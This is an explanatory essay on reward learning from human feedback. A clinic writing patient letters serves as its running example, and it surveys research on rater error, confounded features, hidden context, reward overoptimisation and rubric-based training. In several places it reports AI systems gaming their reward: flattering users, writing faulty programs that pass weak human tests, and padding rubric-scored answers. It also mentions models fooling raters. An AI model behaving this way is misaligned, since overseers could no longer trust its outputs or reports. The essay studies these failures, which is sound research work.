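One commenter disputed the claim even for a system that does optimise ratings, arguing that unlimited selection for high ratings can produce good results if extreme quality is more common than extreme error. The commenter treated each rating as true quality plus an error. If one option in a thousand has a quality above 10, and only one in a million has an error that large, most options with extremely high ratings really are good. If errors that large are more common than quality that high, most of those options are rated highly by mistake. Another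 commenter doubted that this simple case, in which quality and error are independent, describes the real problem. A system that searches for ways to fool its raters may find large errors where quality is low.

If OpenAI is right that rewarding users' approval increased flattery, the GPT-4o update fits the part of Yudkowsky's argument about learning errors. The update does not support his conclusion, because the optimisation was mild, people recognised the result as bad within days, and OpenAI could withdraw it. A more capable system's mistakes might be much harder to recognise.

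### More time, better tools and assistance

Tyre suggested that ratings might be safe if the raters knew everything the system knew, and Wentworth thought this might be enough to avoid the problems they had discussed. Lang and colleagues describe getting a system to reveal what it knows as an unsolved problem, but there are more modest ways to help raters.

Some mistakes disappear when people have longer to look. In Wen and colleagues' story task, people with three minutes were wrong more than 40% of the time even before the model was trained for approval. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. A clinic with few doctors to spare may do better with a few careful judgements than with many hurried ones, because extra judgements don't correct a mistake that most hurried doctors make.

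Tools help if judges use them thoroughly. In the same study, the people checking programs could run their own test cases, but they wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers imitated this by rewarding the model for passing just the two simplest tests, and it learned to write faulty programs that passed the tests people wrote. At the clinic, a screen that automatically showed the patient's recorded dose beside the one in the letter would be more dependable than a button the doctor could press to look it up. Training also helps. Hosking and colleagues suggest that precise instructions and several worked examples could partly stop a judge's overall impression from influencing her view of the facts.

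In assisted evaluation, another model helps the judge, for example by reading the whole record and listing possible errors in the letter. This could show the doctor facts she would not have time to find herself. But if the clinic trained the assistant to win the same doctors' approval, it might learn to sound convincing too, so it should quote the line of the record behind each objection for the doctor to check. The clinic could test this by putting wrong doses into 50 letters and counting how many the doctors catch with and without help. It should also count the correct letters they reject, since an assistant that objects to everything would flag every error.

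## How the learner credits the right dimension

Suppose a doctor has time to read both drafts of a letter, knows the facts, and picks the one she really thinks is better. Her choice still doesn't show what she liked about it. The reward model has to infer that, and it can get it wrong even when she makes no mistakes.

### When gentle letters are also long

Let the value of a letter to the doctor be a weighted sum of its gentleness g and its length l:

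r = w₁g + w₂l.

Her choices depend only on the difference in value between the two letters, w₁Δg + w₂Δl. Sympathy takes words, so suppose that in every pair of drafts each extra point of gentleness comes with 20 extra words. If we count length in units of 20 words, Δl always equals Δg, and the difference in value is

Δr = (w₁ + w₂)Δg.

Her choices reveal only the sum of the two weights, however many of these pairs she judges. If she picks the gentler letter 88% of the time when the letters are a point apart, the sum is 2. She may value gentleness at 2 and length at 0, or the other way round. Or she may dislike extra words and value gentleness at 5 and length at −3. Many learning methods penalise large weights and would set each weight to 1, because those are the smallest weights that fit her choices.

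Comparing two letters of equal length separates the weights, because Δl is zero and her choices depend on w₁ alone. If she still picks the gentler letter 88% of the time, the weight on gentleness is 2 and the weight on length is zero. If she picks it half the time, she was choosing the longer letters for their length. Comparing a short gentle letter with a long blunt one is even more informative. If the two hypotheses are "only gentleness matters" and "only length matters", one choice from that pair multiplies the odds by 7.4, whereas choosing the gentler of two equally long letters multiplies them by only 1.8.

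In practice gentleness and length would be imperfectly correlated, so enough data would separate their effects. But if the differences had a correlation of 0.95, the clinic would need roughly ten times as many comparisons to estimate each weight as precisely as it could if they were uncorrelated.

If the learner mistakenly credits length instead of gentleness, it does no harm as long as the gentle letters are also the long ones. But once the clinic trains its model to maximise the learned reward, the model can earn a high reward by filling every letter to the 150-word limit with directions to the car park.

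### Accurate predictions and useless robots

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this failure in simulated robots. One robot arm had to reach a target, another to feed a patient with a spoon, and a third to scratch an itch on a patient's arm. The researchers used each task's true reward function to answer 52,326 comparisons without error. They fitted a reward model to the answers, tested it on new comparisons, and trained a robot to maximise it.

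| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward functions scored the failing robots above the successful ones, so the problem was in the rewards, not the robots' training. In the reaching task, movements with high reward were slightly faster than average in the reward model's training data. The robot folded its arm and spun far faster than any movement in that data.

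The feeding robot failed for a different reason. Nearly all the example movements approached the mouth from the front, so "further forward" and "closer to the mouth" ranked them in the same order. The reward model learned "further forward", which was the right feature in the wrong form, and its score kept rising as the spoon went past the patient's face and behind the head. A clinic's model could make the same mistake if all the drafts it learned from were too blunt. The doctors would always choose the gentler draft, so the model would never learn that a letter can be too gentle.

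Removing irrelevant features from the reward model's input improved the reaching robot's performance almost in proportion to the number removed. Other remedies were less dependable. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success at feeding from 6% to 60%, but success at scratching only from 0% to 1.3%. Neither larger reward models nor 50 rounds of new comparisons of the robot's latest behaviour reliably helped, though Tien and colleagues call the test of new comparisons preliminary. Larger datasets did produce a roughly correct reward in a running task where the true reward depended almost entirely on speed, which the reward model could observe directly.

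These experiments used small networks and artificial tasks, so the success rates are weak evidence about language models. But developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy on new comparisons, and here that accuracy was nearly useless as a warning. When the researchers added errors to the answers, some models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. The test comparisons came from the same source as the training comparisons, so they contained the same coincidences. A clinic should test its reward model on pairs that break the coincidences, such as short gentle letters against long blunt ones.

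It could also measure what the reward model has credited. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to label the responses in HH-RLHF for 19 features, then estimated how much each feature added to a reward model's score. Training on that dataset raised the contribution of harmlessness from −0.85 to +2.09 points and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. The training had mostly credited what the dataset's makers intended, though the reward model still favored eloquence. It also disagreed with people's choices in 26% of pairs, some of which were probably ambiguous. Like any regression, this method can't separate two features that always occur together.

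Even a reward model that credits the right dimension may not be enough. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) relates these failures to *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a trained system pursues a goal that only coincided with the reward during training. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and agents learned to run right instead of to get the coin.

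### A value the learner cannot represent

A reward model must be able to represent gentleness to credit it. If it can't, and gentle letters tend to be long, it will credit length instead. If gentleness is unrelated to anything the model can represent, the doctor's choices will look careless.

Suppose she values a point of accuracy at 2 and a point of gentleness at 4. In each pair, one letter is a point more accurate than the other and is equally likely to be a point gentler or a point blunter. She picks the more accurate letter 99.8% of the time when it is gentler and 12% of the time when it is blunter, or 56% overall. A learner that can represent only accuracy estimates that a point of accuracy is worth 0.23 to her, about a ninth of its true value. More comparisons would make that estimate more precise but would not correct it.

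The clinic could find out that something was missing by showing her the same pairs again. We calculate that she would repeat her earlier choice 89% of the time, compared with 51% if she were just being careless, which is the learner's explanation.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, built a robot that looks for a similar sign. In their example, a person pushes the robot's arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table, but the robot has no feature for distance to the table. An ordinary learner would choose whichever of its hypotheses fits the push best, even if none fits well. This robot jointly estimates the weights θ and β, which measures how reliably a person's behaviour follows her preferences. If no θ explains the push well, its estimate of β falls.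 With a low β, every θ predicts the push about equally well, so the robot barely changes its beliefs about her preferences.

A low β can mean either that the person is erratic or that the robot lacks a feature, and one push isn't enough to distinguish the two. Bobu and colleagues also warn that a robot with a richer set of hypotheses will more often find one that fits tolerably and attribute the remaining mismatch to noise. It would then take many more corrections to reveal that no single hypothesis fits them all.

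A missing feature can also make a system disobey. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), a robot infers a person's preferences from her orders, then does what it estimates is best for her. If she sometimes gives poor orders and the robot's model of her is right, it eventually serves her better than a robot that always obeys. But if the robot lacks some of the features she cares about, it obeys less than it should, and she may be better off with one that always obeys.

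Milli and colleagues prove that such a robot never follows an order that no set of weights can explain. Suppose the clinic's model represents only length and number of facts, and it has three drafts, one low on both, one medium on both and one high on both. The doctor orders it to send the medium draft because it is the gentlest. No weights on length and facts make that draft the best, so the model never follows her order.

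A proposed safeguard is to check whether the robot would obey the first order it receives. A robot that adopts the weights that make the order most likely should nearly always obey the first one, because it has no other evidence yet. If it would often disobey first orders, it probably lacks a feature and should defer to the person.

A robot that detects a missing feature still has to learn it. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) proposes that a person teach the feature through *feature traces*. The person moves the robot from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, so that the feature's value falls at every step. Someone who wanted the robot to keep away from a laptop could start with the arm above the laptop and move it away. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) describes the full procedure, in which the robot detects that its features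 are incomplete, asks for traces, adds the new feature and updates the reward.

A doctor could do the equivalent by rewriting a cold letter in nine small steps, each gentler than the last. The ten versions give 45 pairs whose order in gentleness is known. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that traces teach only the feature, so the system still needs other feedback to learn how much that feature matters. The method also assumes that the person knows which aspect of the behaviour she was correcting, so the testers who felt that something about GPT-4o was slightly off could not have supplied a trace.

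### Whether large language models already have the features

Most robots in these experiments had a short, hand-written list of features. Reward models for text start from large language models, which were trained on a great deal of text about gentleness and presumably represent it in some form. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) extracted features from Llama-3 models using ordinary text, before using any preference data. One feature responded to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. The researchers then used about 80,000 preference comparisons to learn how much each feature should add to the score.

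This makes a missing feature much less likely, but it makes confounding worse. The features are numbered past 60,000, and although only a small fraction are active at once, a learner with 80,000 comparisons could still easily credit the wrong ones. Bobu and colleagues' warning applies here too, because with that many features, one will nearly always seem to explain a doctor's choices.

Milli and colleagues were more optimistic about irrelevant features. In their simulations, adding them made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than a robot that always obeyed. But they drew the value of every feature independently at random, so no irrelevant feature could consistently stand in for a relevant one. In Tien and colleagues' tasks, irrelevant features were correlated with the reward, as length would be with gentleness.

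A learner can also have the necessary information but lack a usable feature. The reward model for the scratching robot had data on where the tool touched the arm, where it had touched before and how hard it pressed, but it failed to combine these into a feature for scratching. Performance rose sharply when the researchers supplied one, called "scratched". A language model already has many such features, at least for common concepts. I expect it to have one for gentleness, but perhaps not for "safe for a neighbour to read aloud". It could interpret that phrase if a doctor used it, but might not infer the idea from a few dozen of her choices.

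Named features let people correct the credit directly. Zhang, Shi and their colleagues could raise or lower the weight on a single feature. When they did this for safety-related features, scores on the targeted examples shifted as intended, with little change elsewhere. A manager who saw that her reward model rewarded length could set that weight to zero, provided she was sure that length was not what the doctors wanted.

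### Asking about what the data left open

A system can look for features that its data have left uncertain and ask about them, without waiting for someone to notice a confusion. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method for doing this with robots that learn from demonstrations. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee across a table may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and forget about a laptop on the table. She then carries the cup past the laptop at varying distances, as she would if she didn't care about the laptop.

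They model the probability of a demonstrated movement τ as

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ)),

where φᵢ measures feature i, θᵢ is what it is worth to her, and βᵢ is how consistently she attended to it. If βᵢ is zero, the demonstrations carry no information about θᵢ. The method has four steps:

1. The robot calculates how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. A feature that someone is controlling carefully should vary little.
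2. It compares this with simulations in which a robot either did or did not pursue that feature, and picks the set of features that the person most probably neglected. A language model first removes features that seem irrelevant to the task.
3. It tells her what it is unsure about, for example how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations.
4. It learns the weights from both sets, relying on the new demonstrations for the features it named and on the original ones for the rest.

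In simulation, this generally recovered the true reward faster than asking about features at random. Twelve people then taught a real robot arm. When the robot named the neglected feature, their extra demonstrations improved its learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst test movements. When it asked for more demonstrations without saying why, the learned reward worsened by 0.018.

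The fourth step accounts for most of this difference. Without it, demonstrations that followed an explanation also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When the researchers applied the same weighting to every condition, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. So the explanation helped mainly because it showed the learner what each demonstration was evidence about. The robot always named the right feature in this study, so the study did not test whether it could find that feature itself.

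In the clinic's archive, gentleness hardly varies because tired doctors wrote every letter bluntly. The method would wrongly treat that consistency as evidence that they had chosen the tone with care.

Someone who neglected a feature in one demonstration may find it hard to demonstrate in a second. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot therefore produces two movements and asks the person which is better. It starts with confident estimates of the weights for features the person taught well, no estimate for the neglected ones, and weights near zero for the irrelevant ones. It chooses the pair of movements whose comparison should most reduce its uncertainty about the weights, measured in bits.

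The same criterion would help distinguish the effect of gentleness from that of length. Suppose the clinic's model assigns equal probability to two possibilities: only gentleness matters, or only length does. A pair in which the gentler letter is correspondingly longer then provides no information about which is true. Two equally long letters that differ by a point in gentleness provide 0.13 bits on average, and a short gentle letter paired with a long blunt one provides 0.47.

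In simulation, the new starting beliefs improved the learned reward over a standard method by 13.0% on average after five questions, and by 11.3% after ten. In a study with 12 people, the starting beliefs and an explanation of what to focus on each improved the result, and they worked better together. Here too, the researchers told the robot which features people had neglected.

In the longer simulations, explanations sometimes hurt performance. If the robot kept telling the person to consider only one feature, it learned a lot about that feature but nothing about how to balance it against the others, so performance rose and then fell. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the feature the robot had named. Similarly, a clinic that asked its doctors only which letter was gentler could end up with a model that sacrifices accuracy for gentleness.

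Both methods need a list of candidate features and can ask about the laptop only because it is on that list. The language model that shortens the list may also remove the feature that matters. In the first study, the model was told to keep a feature only if a typical person would expect trouble from ignoring it, and to drop it if in doubt. That rule suits a fork on the table, but it would tend to exclude whatever is unusual about a particular clinic.

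### When several people give the feedback

A learner can also misattribute feedback because it doesn't know who gave it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's feedback but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the judge is or how she understood the question. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so it learns not to mention the grants, which greatly harms the few students who need them.

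The clinic could have the same problem if it asked patients to compare two letters, one that names the diagnosis and one that asks the patient to ring for the result. Suppose 60% of patients read their own post and the other 40% have a neighbour read it aloud to them. These percentages are illustrative, and we assume that everyone always picks the letter they prefer.

| Letter | Value to patients who read their own post | Value to patients whose neighbour reads it | Average value | Share who choose it |
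|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the diagnosis | 6 | 0 | 3.6 | 60% |
| Asks the patient to ring | 5 | 10 | 7.0 | 40% |

A reward model trained on these choices scores the first letter 0.41 points higher, and a system that maximises the score will name the diagnosis to everyone, including the minority who preferred privacy. The model has no input that distinguishes the two groups, so it represents their disagreement as inconsistent choices by one person who mildly prefers the first letter.

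Collecting more comparisons would not help. If the minority valued the second letter at 1 instead of 10, they would make the same choices, but the letter's average value would be 3.4 and naming the diagnosis would be better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

They also prove that standard training, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, instead ranks outputs by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others. Under this rule, adding an option can reverse the ranking of two others. For example, the developer might add a third letter that says only that a result has arrived. Patients who read their own post like it least, and the others rank it between the first two. The letter that names the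 diagnosis wins 60% of its comparisons on average. The letter that asks the patient to ring wins 40% against the first letter and 100% against the new one, an average of 70%. It now scores highest, although no patient has changed their mind about the original two letters. The developer's choice of drafts can therefore determine which patients' value the training favors.

People also have a reason to answer insincerely. The 60% could return their favourite letter to first place by pretending to prefer the vague letter to the one that asks them to ring.

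Even when people disagree, standard training ranks the letters correctly by average value under mild conditions, as long as opinions vary around the average in the same way for every letter. The ranking can be wrong when a particular letter matters much more to some people than to others. Ranking by average value also gives the most influence to the people with the most extreme preferences, so it is not always the right standard.

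Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, *distributional preference learning*, gives each output a range of possible values instead of a single score. In one version, each output has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that people prefer output a to output b is

Φ((μₐ − μᵦ) / √(σₐ² + σᵦ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ indicates that people's judgements of the output depend on something the model cannot see. A statistic called r² summarises this for a whole dataset as the share of variation in value that the outputs themselves explain.

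They tested the method on HH-RLHF, in which some judges chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They did not tell the model which criterion each judge had used. For this version of the method, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined. The lower value showed that the model was missing information that affected the judges' choices.

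They then looked at *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data ranked the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of the prompts. A second version of their method estimates a probability for each of several possible values of an answer. It ranked the harmful answer higher for 32.1% of the prompts when it used the average value, but for only 13.4% when it used a value near the bottom of each answer's range. This change didn't affect how well it judged helpfulness, which was slightly worse than the ordinary model in both cases. The improvement thus came from ranking answers lower when the judges disagreed about them.

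In the clinic, the same caution would favour asking patients to ring, since the worst value of that letter is 5 and the worst value of the other is 0. But the system would have to estimate those values from comparisons, which can't always reveal them. The method also can't identify the unhappy patients or what they want. It can only flag letters that people disagree about, so that someone at the clinic can ask why. If the answer is that neighbours are reading the post, the clinic can record which patients this affects and give the reward model that information. The system could then learn to name the diagnosis to some patients and ask the others to ring.

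## Keeping the value as the system improves

Suppose the clinic's reward model scores gentleness correctly in the drafts the doctors compared. The clinic then trains its letter-writing model on the reward model's scores, and the letters become gentler than any draft the doctors judged. One opens with three sentences of sympathy and mentions the scan only at the end. The reward model has to score that letter too, but the doctors' choices contain no evidence of where gentleness stops helping.

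The clinic can go on asking doctors about the new letters, or it can write what it has learned into the specification.

### How far a reward model can be pushed

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as developers optimise harder against a fixed reward model. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They generated 100,000 comparisons with the gold model and used most of them to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

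They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself. In both cases they measured how far the answers had moved by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of different answers before and after optimisation. With d as its square root, the gain in gold score, R, closely followed these formulas:

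Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much real improvement the proxy delivers, and β reflects how quickly the proxy goes wrong as the answers move away from where they started.

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, values we chose for illustration, choosing the best of 6 drafts raises true quality by 0.74, and choosing the best of 150 raises it by 1.00. Choosing the best of 22,000 raises it by only 0.75, about what the clinic would get from six. The researchers developed the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

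Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall in true quality to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, for example, the proxy may learn that longer is better without limit. The researchers had seen optimised models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Random errors in the proxy would not normally explain the fall. If the errors were normally distributed and varied as much as true quality does, true quality would still rise by half as much as the proxy score.

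Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both reduced overoptimisation. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point merely had the same effect as stopping training early. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not overoptimise more than one with 1.2 billion, which is encouraging for anyone who expects to upgrade. But both were sizes of the long-obsolete GPT-3, and Gao and colleagues warned that the pattern might not hold once models could deliberately manipulate a reward model. Their gold model was also correct by definition, so the curves don't reflect the errors of human judges.

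Some newer methods train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when GPT-4 judged quality. Correcting for length did not eliminate the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. A clinic that had removed its reward model's bias towards long letters would therefore still have to watch for other errors.

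### What more comparisons buy

A clinic might hope to avoid all this by collecting a very large set of comparisons at the start. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much that helps. In their model, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Optimising further brings no benefit once K exceeds about log M, and may do harm.

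The logarithm comes from the statistics of choosing the best answer from a set. Comparisons can at most show which of the answers they cover is best, and if the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of a thousand is only moderately better than the best of a hundred. Each further batch of comparisons therefore adds less.

To test this, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99% of the variation in this score, compared with 57% for M itself. Plain log M did equally well for that proxy, so the exact formula is uncertain, but both imply slow growth. If the gain is proportional to √log M, going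 from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by about 40%. For best-of-n sampling, doubling the comparisons justifies roughly doubling the number of drafts to choose from.

Aouad and colleagues also used a model in place of people. Their theory assumes that the developer chooses every pair in advance, knowing nothing about which answers are good. They leave to future work the case where earlier results guide the choice of later pairs. The clinic would be in that situation if it kept asking doctors about its newest letters.

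### Asking again as the outputs change

In online feedback collection, people keep judging the current model's outputs and the developers keep updating the reward model, as Christiano and colleagues did to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. When they instead collected all the feedback at the start for the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced extremely long rallies. A person still giving feedback could have seen those rallies and corrected the agent.

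Gao and colleagues extended their formula to this case. If the developer covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gain becomes

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.2 and d is 10 (again our own choices). One round gives a gain of 0.39, two rounds give 1.78 and four give 3.17. Doubling the number of rounds adds the same amount each time, so the second round adds more than the third or fourth. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add across rounds. Fresh feedback also doesn't reduce the ordinary errors that α reflects.

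*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF in simulation, again with a gold model. Overoptimisation decreased over successive rounds as the reward models improved, but the gains began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared. Restarting from the original language model in each round was the most robust approach, although it limited how far optimisation could go. These results agree with the proof that repeatedly revising an incomplete objective can help, and suggest that real revisions stop helping sooner than ideal ones.

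Online collection takes a lot of time from the clinic's doctors. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. At a minute each, 2,000 comparisons would take about 33 hours, and the next round would need more. Newer reward models may need fewer, but comparisons become less informative as the letters improve, because two good drafts tend to differ only slightly in gentleness.

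The doctors may also change their criteria between rounds, so the letters may seem to have changed when only the judging has. Feedback has to be of the right kind as well as recent. OpenAI was collecting fresh thumbs-up ratings from users when its GPT-4o update became more flattering, and more frequent ratings from the same users might have encouraged the same fault.

### Writing the value down

After a few hundred comparisons, the clinic's manager may be able to say what the doctors want, for example that a letter with a serious diagnosis should express sympathy before giving instructions. She can add that rule to the specification, apply it to the next thousand letters with almost no extra work, and reuse it with a new model. Doctors who disagree with the rule can point to the words they object to.

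Developers increasingly train on written criteria of this kind. A rubric lists the criteria for a good answer with a weight for each, a language model marks which ones an answer meets, and the weighted total becomes the reward. The rubric is therefore a proxy objective and can fail like any other proxy.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a case similar to the clinic's, in which researchers trained models for clinical consultations on a rubric. Coverage rose by 5 points, but appropriateness fell by 28, to less than half its starting level. The fall showed up only on criteria that the researchers had kept out of training, so a developer who looked at the usual score would have seen progress. Two language models that compared the answers without a rubric also chose the untrained model's answers more often, one in about two thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all of them.

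One possible cause is that the grader credits answers with meeting criteria they do not meet. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures this by having a stronger model from another family mark the same answers and comparing the two sets of marks. But a better grader solves only part of the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained model beat its original version when strong graders used the rubric, but lost when similar graders judged the answers as a whole. The rubric rewarded completeness and did much less to penalise wordiness, irrelevance or factual errors, so training produced long answers that covered everything but were worse to read.

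In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found that a rising total score can hide a decline even in qualities the rubric includes. They divided rubrics into dimensions and saw some dimensions get steadily worse as the total improved, because training favoured the dimensions with the most criteria. If the clinic's rubric had nine criteria about medical facts and one about tone, a model could fail the tone criterion and still score 90%.

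Researchers have proposed several repairs. Rubric dropout leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model doesn't keep optimising the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defective rubrics before training begins. Xia and colleagues compare answers on each dimension separately, so that dimensions with many criteria don't dominate. But dropping or rebalancing criteria cannot add one that nobody wrote, so the clinic still needs a way to notice what its list leaves out.

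### Adding criteria during training

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches by extending the rubric while the model trains. The method starts with rubrics that people wrote for each question. One rubric gives an answer about testing for carbon dioxide 9 points if it mentions that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds irrelevant chemistry still gets the 9 points, and the rubric's writer could hardly have listed every irrelevance in advance.

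At each training step, the method does the following for every question:

1. The current model writes eight answers, and a control model writes eight more. The control is either the original model or the model from the previous step.
2. A language model, o3-mini, compares the answers in pairs and lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover. It turns the useful ones into new criteria and gives each a weight.
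3. A further pass merges duplicates, which usually leaves about eight new criteria.
4. Another language model scores the current answers on the old and new criteria together, and those scores guide the next update.

The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters. The table shows how often its answers won on two public benchmarks that use a language model as the judge. The middle column adjusts for the judge's tendency to favour long answers.

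| Training | AlpacaEval wins | AlpacaEval wins, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Fixed human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| New criteria from comparison with the original model | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
| New criteria from comparison with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

I find the length-adjusted results in the middle column more interesting than the headline rise from 46.4% to 55.0%. After adjusting for length, the fixed rubrics produced no improvement on AlpacaEval, while the new criteria added between 2.4 and 3.5 points, a modest gain that length doesn't explain. Comparing pairs of answers also worked better than giving o3-mini one answer at a time, which reached 48.1% before the adjustment.

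Many of the new criteria required evidence, steps that a reader could reproduce, or advice that would work in practice. Others were meant to discourage gaming, including one that required that the answer "avoids over-specification and over-enumeration". The original rubric writers had mostly described what a good answer contains, while the comparisons revealed faults in the answers the model was now producing.

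No person took part in those comparisons; o3-mini determined which differences mattered, which direction was better and how much weight to give each. It can flag that the latest letters have become more apologetic, which a busy manager might not have noticed, but it has only general knowledge for judging whether this clinic wants apologetic letters. Given the same rubric and drafts, it would tend to add the same criteria whether the clinic wanted gentle letters or blunt ones.

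Rezaei and colleagues prove that the error in each training step is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. If gentleness matters a great deal and is missing, training may go badly wrong. Adding it with the right weight lowers the limit on the error. The proof treats true quality as a weighted sum of criteria, and it does not guarantee that the criteria a model adds are among the true ones.

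The clinic could get the missing information by treating each new criterion as a proposal. A doctor would see "expresses regret before giving instructions" beside the two letters that prompted it, and accept, reverse or reject it. She would also catch obvious mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, the question is how to synthesise a hydrocarbon, but the criteria listed for one version of the method are about protecting human neurons. Perhaps the researchers pasted in the wrong list, but anyone who reads it can see that something is wrong, whereas they couldn't spot a faulty number inside a reward model by reading it.

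### Getting the criteria from people

An alternative is to reverse Constitutional AI and derive written principles from choices that people have already made. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this. A language model reads pairs of answers along with people's choices between them and suggests principles that might explain those choices. The method groups similar suggestions, tests how well each one predicts the choices, and keeps a short list that lets a language model reproduce as many of the choices as possible.

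This method turns thousands of comparisons into a page the manager can read. Like a reward model, it can mistake length for gentleness, but the manager would at least see "prefer the longer letter" written down and could ask the doctors whether they meant it.

In *CoVal*, a study for OpenAI, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked people directly for their criteria. They recruited about 1,000 participants from 19 countries and showed each of them up to 20 invented requests on contested subjects, such as whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. For each request, participants ranked four responses, then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also add their own.

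Participants compared actual responses before anyone asked them for rules. However, the ready-made criteria may have influenced what they wrote, and nobody else rated the criteria that a participant added. The researchers used language models to remove unusable entries, including comments like "I like this" that give no reason, which left 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria. A person with a tacit value might be unable to give a reason, so her value could reach the dataset through her ranking but not through the rubric.

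The full version of the dataset keeps criteria that contradict each other. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to avoid religious commentary and another is to include the Islamic context. The core version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria for each request, and the researchers acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

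They then tested whether the criteria predicted judgements of new responses. Nearly 1,000 people, about 300 of whom had not taken part before, ranked three responses to each of a set of requests drawn from a pool of 140. When two responses had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores agreed with the crowd's average ranking on about 75% of pairs.

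The second figure is higher partly because averaging removes individual differences. If 70% of people prefer response A, a rubric that always favours A will always match the majority but will match individuals only 70% of the time. Even so, 60% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The core version did as well as the full one, so four criteria contained nearly all the predictive information in the full set, which averaged 15. For the clinic, a short list written after reading real drafts might describe the doctors' shared view fairly well but poorly predict what any one of them wants.

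Hitzig and colleagues present these scores mainly as a diagnostic tool. They warn that a model trained to maximise them might produce wordy answers that meet each item superficially, as happened in the rubric experiments. They also show that written criteria, unlike a bare preference score, let people remove individual items they disagree with. In one example, a parent wants to talk to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay, and the core rubric asks the model to encourage an expression of unconditional love. Someone who thinks a model should not push that norm can delete the item and see whether the ranking of the models changes.

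### Who decides what goes into the specification

The rankings behind CoVal came from an earlier exercise in which OpenAI compared the public's judgements with its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that participants largely agreed with the Spec and that the company changed it in response to some of the disagreements.

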